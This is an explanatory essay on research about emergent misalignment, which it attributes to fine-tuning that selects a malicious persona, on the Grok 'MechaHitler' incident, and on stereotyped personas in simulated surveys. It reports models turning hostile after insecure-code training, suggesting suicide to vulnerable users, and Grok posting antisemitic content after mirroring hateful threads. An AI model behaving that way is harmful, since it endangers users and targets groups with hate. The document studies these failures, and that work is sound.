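Bayes's rule shows how an intention could have such a large effect. Suppose a model starts with three possible characters for its assistant. A reliable programmer has a weight of 98.9% and inserts a security flaw in 1% of answers. A careless one has a weight of 1% and inserts a flaw in 30% of answers. A malicious one has a weight of 0.1% and inserts a flaw in 90%. The table shows their weights after the model learns from insecure examples.

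| Insecure examples | Reliable | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 71.7% | 21.8% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 49.8% | 44.8% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 96.0% |

The malicious character starts with a weight of one in a thousand but becomes dominant after five examples, because it predicts them best. If the user asks for insecure code and all three characters are equally likely to supply it, the characters' weights don't change. Marks and colleagues give the same explanation for inoculation prompting, in which developers add a request for the bad behavior to the training prompts to stop it from spreading.

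By this arithmetic, 6,000 examples should leave no doubt that the assistant is malicious, yet most of GPT-4o's answers remained harmless after fine-tuning. One reason may be that the new character appears mainly in contexts like the training data. Betley and colleagues found more misaligned answers when they asked for replies written as code.

The importance of intention is also less certain in smaller models. Nadaf fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the two versions of the code. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on the insecure version and 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational version. The first training step pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers when the code had no educational reason, but the model trained on the insecure version didn't end up giving more of them.

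Training on numbers alone can have a similar effect. Betley and colleagues trained models on number sequences written by a model instructed to be evil. The sequences often included 666 and 911, which a reader might take as a hint about the author. However, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a misaligned model's number sequences can pass on misalignment even after researchers remove numbers with such associations. No human reader would infer from the remaining numbers that the author was malicious, so evidence about character that people could recognise can't be the whole explanation.

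The same mechanism can select a character who isn't extreme. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did for part of the late nineteenth century. Most people who used those names lived then, so the examples pointed to a Victorian writer. Such writers must be a small minority in a corpus drawn mainly from the web.

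### The "toxic persona" and its sources

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for a villainous character in GPT-4o's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits this activity into separate features, here 2.1 million. They picked out 1,000 features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice, then added each one to the original model to see whether its answers became misaligned.

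The most powerful of these features was the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. In a public collection of web text, the feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the other leading features were active on sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

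Fiction and satire complicate the salient-authors hypothesis, because writers often don't share the views they put on the page. A novelist can write a murderer's speech without being murderous, and a satirist who recommends a reckless scheme is usually arguing against it. Much of the villainy a model learns may come from fiction and jokes written by sensible people.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched one million web documents for those that most strongly activated similar features in four open models. These were mainly blogs, political or moral opinion posts, and fan pages about fictional characters. Villains, domination and manipulation were recurring themes. The documents came from Olmo 3's training data, used as a substitute because the four models' own training data is secret. The sample also contained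 equal shares of all 24 topics, so it can't show how common such documents are on the web.

Vetter and colleagues then fine-tuned models on documents they had found. An AI model cleaned up the human-written text, and a prompt turned each document into an answer. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in Gemma 3 27B, and by then 32% of its answers were incoherent. When another model used the same documents only as inspiration for new questions and answers, Gemma's rate reached 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of its answers incoherent. New questions and answers inspired by random documents gave a rate of 4.0%.

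Dark subject matter therefore helped turn the assistant into a villain, but human-written text about villains did not do so reliably. Vetter and colleagues suggest that successful training attaches a character from pretraining to the assistant's role. A blog post about a villain may do this poorly because it doesn't read like something an assistant would write. Their experiment can't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of the machine-written style.

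Nadaf tested whether the character exists before fine-tuning by running the same text through the untouched Qwen model twice, once with its speaker described as reckless and once as cautious. The difference in the model's internal activity gave a small set of directions representing that contrast. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding these directions to the untouched model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

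This is strong causal evidence, but it comes from a single model, and the blocked model also didn't learn the narrow behavior. Because that model had already been through post-training, the result can't show that the directions came from pretraining. Better evidence for that comes from Betley and colleagues, who produced emergent misalignment in a base model, and from the evil persona vector that appeared early in Olmo 3's pretraining.

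### Grok in July 2025

A deployed assistant can change character without new training. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic stereotypes, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with Jewish people, it named Adolf Hitler. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust.

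Early reports blamed a line that xAI had added to Grok's system prompt the weekend before and removed that Tuesday. The line told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. After its own investigation, xAI blamed other instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company's explanation that an update late on 7 July had accidentally reactivated old instructions. They stayed active for 16 hours.

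xAI said it had found the harmful lines through experiments, and Willison (2025) reprints its statement. One line told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to match the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. The company concluded that Grok had followed the tone of earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused.

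A mixture of authors would behave in much the same way. Base models tend to continue a hostile prompt, such as a thread of antisemitic posts, with more hostility, and the instructions told Grok to respond in kind. In a friendly thread about gardening, the same instructions would probably have produced friendly replies.

xAI also said that the cause was independent of the underlying language model, in a statement quoted by Wccftech. That can be true only of the trigger. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so Grok must have drawn that material from its training, from posts it read on X, or from both. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, thinks that both probably played a role. The posts that became famous were also the worst of the day, and users had set out to provoke some of them, so they can't show how often Grok was hostile.

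### Dominant or available

Vetter and colleagues tested whether almost any disturbance would release hostile characters, as we would expect if those characters dominated these models and post-training merely held them back. In three of their models, they strengthened 50 features picked at random from those that fine-tuning had changed most. The average rate of misaligned answers was between 0.06% and 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for features chosen for their meaning. The disturbance had to push the model towards a particular kind of character.

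Safety training wasn't suppressing a generally malicious character either. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o without it, which gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. After fine-tuning on bad advice, this version became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. The change was also easy to undo. After insecure-code training had made the ordinary model misaligned, training it on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%.

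But fine-tuning does seem to produce villains unusually easily. Bad medical advice, bad car repair advice and insecure code could each have taught a model to play someone incompetent, but each sometimes taught it to play someone malicious instead. A villain may explain many kinds of bad behavior at once, as in the example with the three programmers. Fiction also describes villains often and clearly, which may contribute.

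The amount of such text in pretraining probably matters as well. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. Researchers have yet to vary the number of human villains in the pretraining data and then fine-tune each model on the same insecure code. If a small increase in villains produced a much larger increase in misaligned answers, that would support the salient-authors hypothesis better than any of these experiments do.

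## Why models asked to play people produce caricatures

Companies and researchers also ask chat models to play particular people, such as a religious pensioner or a young Democrat, and use the answers as a cheap substitute for a survey. Critics say that the models flatten groups, so that every simulated Democrat gives much the same answer, and that they exaggerate groups, so that simulated Democrats and Republicans disagree far more than real ones do. Both can be true of one model, because flattening reduces the variation within each group, while exaggeration increases the differences between groups.

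### Differences between groups and within them

The variance of a set of answers is the square of their standard deviation. When the answers come from several groups, it splits into two parts:

total variance = variance of the group averages + average variance within the groups

Flattening lowers the variance within groups, while exaggeration moves the group averages apart. The table shows both in an invented example with two groups of equal size.

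| | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Group averages | −0.5 and 0.5 | −1 and 1 |
| Standard deviation within each group | 2 | 0.8 |
| Variance between groups | 0.25 | 1 |
| Variance within groups | 4 | 0.64 |
| Overall standard deviation | 2.06 | 1.28 |
| Share of variance explained by group | 6% | 61% |

The simulated people are caricatures in the sense that their group determines their views more than it does among real people. Their answers vary less overall than real people's, but their group explains ten times as much of the variation. If the answers follow bell curves, a random member of the higher-scoring group has a 64% chance of scoring above a random member of the other group among real people, and a 96% chance among simulated people.

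No single figure measures both the lost spread and the wider gap between the groups. The dispersion ratio, 0.62 here, reflects only the lost spread. The share explained by group can rise without any exaggeration. It would also be 61% if the group averages were correct and the standard deviation within each group fell to 0.4.

Models can also flatten groups without exaggerating the differences between them. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), simulated members of a group gave more similar associations than real members did. But the simulated groups, like the real ones, hardly differed from one another.

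### Group identity in simulated surveys

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) measured how much of the variation in answers to the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey is explained by respondents' groups. The study gave two Claude models and two tuned Llama models the demographic profiles of real respondents and asked how each person would answer. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5% of the variation among real Americans and up to 67% among the models' answers.

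Those are the most dramatic cases. Across all the questions and groups tested in the US survey, the median excess was between 3 and 10 percentage points, depending on the model and the prompt. Some of that may be a sampling artefact, because the human figures come from the full survey while the models' come from about 100 respondents per question. In a sample that small, seven political categories would explain about 6% of the variation even if politics made no difference, but chance can't explain a figure of 67%.

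Larger models did no better. When prompts asked for a single answer, the larger model in each family had the higher median excess in both surveys. The smaller models may only look less stereotyped, because a model that answers erratically adds random variance within each group.

The differences between group averages were also larger than in the real surveys. In single answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median gap between the highest and lowest groups was 2.3 times the real gap in the US survey and 2.5 times in the international one. One question asked whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people. The model's answers differed by 74 percentage points between education levels, while real answers differed by less than 5.

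The profiles didn't help the models predict individuals either. Chen and colleagues built a simple table of the most common answer among people with similar demographics. The table was right 58.9% of the time in the US survey, and the best model only matched it. In the international survey, the table was right 38.8% of the time, while the models' single answers were right 17% to 25% of the time.

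Tuned models nearly always give their most probable answer, which could cause part of the exaggeration. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) also found this pattern with repeated poll questions. Suppose that 55% of one group and 45% of another agree with a statement, so that group explains 1% of the variance. If a model estimates both percentages correctly but always gives each group's likelier answer, everyone in one group agrees, everyone in the other disagrees, and group explains 100%. The overall standard deviation is unchanged, so the dispersion ratio would be 1. However, Chen and colleagues also found a positive excess when they asked the models for the probability of every option, which suggests that giving the most probable answer is only part of the explanation.

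*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured flattening and exaggeration separately. The researchers gave seven tuned models the profiles of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents and asked 55 questions. In six of the models, answers varied less within groups than real people's answers did, and in five, groups differed more from each other than the real groups did.

They also counted how often a simulated person was closer to the typical answers of their group than the real respondent was. Another real member of the group would be closer about half the time. The simulated person was closer 81% of the time for GPT-5.1 and 83% for Qwen2.5 72B, but only 28% for Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers may have been mostly noise. Any careful guess from a short profile would also be close to the group's typical answers, so this is a fault only when researchers treat the guesses as a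 population.

### Caricature in free text

The best-known measure of caricature in free text comes from Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*. They had GPT-4 write as a persona on a topic, as an unspecified person on the same topic, and as the persona with no topic. A text can count as a caricature only if a classifier can tell it from the unspecified person's text, which they call individuation. It must also exaggerate:

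exaggeration = (s − s_topic) / (s_persona − s_topic)

Here s is the text's average similarity to a direction that runs from words typical of the topic to words typical of the persona. The other two terms are the same measurement for the unspecified person's text and for the persona's text with no topic. A score of 0 means the persona discusses the topic as the unspecified person would, and a score of 1 means the persona writes as if no topic had been given. When asked about computers and electronics, for instance, a simulated nonbinary person wrote mainly about identity and activism.

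In simulated forum posts, the scores were highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. They were higher for broad subjects such as health than for specific ones such as overcoming a fear of driving. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) similarly found that Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas described themselves in more stereotyped and less varied language than personas from other ethnic groups did.

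The measure compares GPT-4's texts only with one another, so it can't show whether real members of a group also talk about their identity more than average. It can also miss stereotypes. The simulated women scored low, even though one of them praised a new vacuum cleaner when given no topic.

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) asked 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups open questions, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society. Four chat models answered the same questions while playing members of those groups. The models' answers were less varied than people's on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three. Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 made its text nonsensical and still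 didn't match the human variety in meaning.

Political posts show exaggeration more clearly. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,186 real users of X who had discussed the 2024 US presidential election. Six models replied to posts that the real users had answered. In one condition, each model received only a score for the user's political leaning. In the other, it received the user's name, biography and 30 past posts.

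When DeepSeek was given only a user's political leaning, its replies for Republican users supported their side about 45% of the time. Adding the user's past posts raised the figure to 95%. But it also made the replies for neutral users more partisan, and the share that stayed neutral fell from 71% to 13%. The simulated users also relied heavily on hashtags and emojis to signal their politics. People used hashtags in 4% of their posts and emojis in 13%, while Mistral's replies included them in more than 49% of cases. A rainbow emoji appeared nearly 20 times as often in DeepSeek's posts as in people's.

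About 5% of the real replies were toxic. Models given only the user's political leaning were toxic less often, but Google's models exceeded the human rate when given past posts. The prompt may have encouraged some of this, because it included the instruction to reply "according to your profile", whereas a real user can answer a post about the election without displaying a whole political identity.

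### Polarised personas in a simulated social network

Exaggerated individuals can distort a whole simulated society. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, built personas from a large survey of American voters and let 500 of them repost and follow one another on an imitation of Twitter. Each persona listed facts such as age, religion, job and hobbies, along with party and vote. It also described the respondent as loving any politician or organisation they had rated 90 or more out of 100, and hating any they had rated 10 or less.

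Before the simulation began, the personas overstated the gap between how people feel about their own party and how they feel about the other by 15 points on a 100-point scale. Every simulated Democrat and Republican described members of the other party as hypocritical, selfish and mean. Once the network was running, almost none of them followed anyone from the other party.

The researchers then deleted statements from the personas, starting with the loves and hates. This made the gap in feelings match the survey but hardly changed judgments of the other party's character. When they also deleted party membership, those judgments softened and cross-party following rose more than it did after any other deletion. When they deleted the vote too, cross-party following approached the 21.5% recorded among US legislators on Twitter. Deleting the same statements only from the biographies that other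 users could see had little effect.

The simulation therefore became more realistic in some respects when the model was given less information about the respondents. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the cause is salience. A survey records where someone stands on an issue but often not how much they care about it. A persona turns each answer into an instruction that always applies, whereas a real voter who dislikes a politician may rarely think about it.

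No set of deletions matched all the real measurements. Once enough facts had been deleted for simulated Democrats to follow enough Republicans, the gap in feelings was smaller than in the survey. Deleting facts may just offset one error with another. The comparison networks were also unusual, since one consisted of elected officials and another of people who followed politicians.

### Possible causes

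Two of these studies attribute the caricatures to the way models learn to predict text. Wang and colleagues argue that the usual loss rewards likely answers and so erases variety within groups, while Nudo and colleagues argue that it gives extra weight to slogans and other striking words. Neither team tested its explanation, and neither effect follows from the loss itself, which is lowest when a model matches the frequencies in its training text.

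Short descriptions are a more plausible cause. In *Alignment Fine-tuning is Character Writing*, the blogger guive gave a model a 300-word description of a half-French character, and the model, playing her, immediately began talking about wine and cheese. The model played her well when the prompt contained the full story she appears in. A short description leaves out most of a person, so the model has to fill in the rest.

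The details that models add can be strange. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o answers to a personality questionnaire and asked it to invent the person who had given them. About 99% of the people it invented were white and 29% were nonbinary. When the researchers changed the answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and disregard for convention, the nonbinary share rose to 89%. GPT-3.5 made about 90% of its characters women whether or not the score was raised, so different models evidently fill in the same missing details with different stereotypes.

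In an informal test of short descriptions, guive gave the base version of Llama 3.1 part of the system prompt that xAI had published after Grok's outburst. guive also included sample dialogues based on replies to an Elon Musk post that had asked for politically incorrect facts. The model gave answers about Hitler similar to Grok's. Getting such answers took more tries after guive replaced names that resembled Grok and xAI, so the first result may have been partly parody. The offensive sample dialogues also make it hard to isolate the effect of the short description.

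Stereotypes in the source text could make even a perfect text predictor produce caricatures, because people who announce their identity aren't typical of their group. Suppose 10% of French people's posts about their weekends mention wine, but 40% of those beginning "As a French person" do. A model given that opening should mention wine 40% of the time. It would then reproduce the web accurately but caricature the French, even though it gave no writer more influence than the prompt justifies.

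Some of the text about a group also comes from outsiders. To test whether models reflect this, Wang and colleagues asked participants to answer as members of groups they didn't belong to. On some questions, the models' answers for nonbinary people and people with impaired vision were closer to these imitations than to the answers of real members. For example, when a model played a person with impaired vision, its answer about immigration began with a statement that it couldn't see the border.

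For Black personas, most models' answers moved closer to those of real group members when the prompt used a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of a label such as "Black man". This fits the explanation, since an author's name often accompanies their writing, while explicit labels often come from other people. One of the four models had been fine-tuned on chat data with the moralising removed, so safety training isn't necessary for the effect. But because all four had been fine-tuned, the experiment can't show that pretraining alone is enough.

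*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) compared base models with their tuned versions, scoring how expert their writing sounded when they wrote as members of different groups. Tuning generally raised the scores but left the order of the groups much the same. This suggests the differences between groups come from pretraining, but not that they are larger than the differences between real people. The persona's occupation affected the scores far more than its demographic group did.

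Post-training is the best-supported explanation for flattening, since it also reduces variety when a model isn't playing anyone. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) compared personas written by several tuned versions of Llama 2 70B. Variety of meaning was 0.54 after SFT, 0.48 after further DPO, and 0.42 in Meta's own version, trained with RLHF. Meta used different training data, so RLHF may not explain the lower score. The study also included no base model.

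It is less clear whether post-training also exaggerates the differences between groups. Occhipinti and colleagues found that demographic profiles helped base models more reliably than tuned ones. None of these studies splits a base model's variance into differences between groups and differences within them. Such an analysis would have to allow for noise. In the invented example, adding random variation with a standard deviation of 4 to the simulated answers would lower the share explained by group from 61% to 6%. That would match the figure for real people, even though the group averages would still be twice as far apart as they should be.

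### What richer personas change

More information about a person reduces caricature only if it makes them less predictable from their group. The half-French character improved when the model could read a whole story about her, but Nudo and colleagues' simulated users became more partisan when the model could read 30 of their posts about an election. Unrelated facts may have no effect. When Michailidis and colleagues told half of their personas that they loved soccer and half that they hated it, political polarisation didn't change.

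Liu and colleagues tested personas with an opinion unusual for their group, such as a liberal who supports more military spending. These personas exaggerated their group less than conventional ones did, but the models expressed the assigned opinion less reliably. On political subjects, 92.5% of statements supported the assigned opinion when it was typical of the persona's group, compared with 75.9% when it was not. Real people often hold opinions that are unusual for their group. In one survey, 44.5% of Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most closely associated with the other side.

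Models can give less stereotyped answers when details about a person come up in conversation rather than in a list of traits. Zhong and colleagues replaced the profiles with chats about careers or investments that gradually revealed details about the person. On average, the simulated person was then closer to their group's typical answers than the real respondent was 44% of the time, down from 66% with profiles. The distances between groups' answers also fell below the real ones in five of the seven models. But in five models, the answers matched the real respondent's less well than they had with a profile.

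Summaries of a person's values can make the problem worse. When Zhong and colleagues added such summaries, taken from survey data, to GPT-5.1's profiles, the share of simulated people closer to the group's centre rose from 81% to 93%.

For some purposes, asking a model for the probability of each answer works better than having it simulate one person at a time. In the US survey, Chen and colleagues' models came much closer to the real distribution of answers this way. But percentages for separate questions don't show which opinions go together. A simulated public could match the real result on every question in a poll and still contain too few liberals who want a larger army. Even personas with long backstories get those connections wrong, according to research reviewed in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026).
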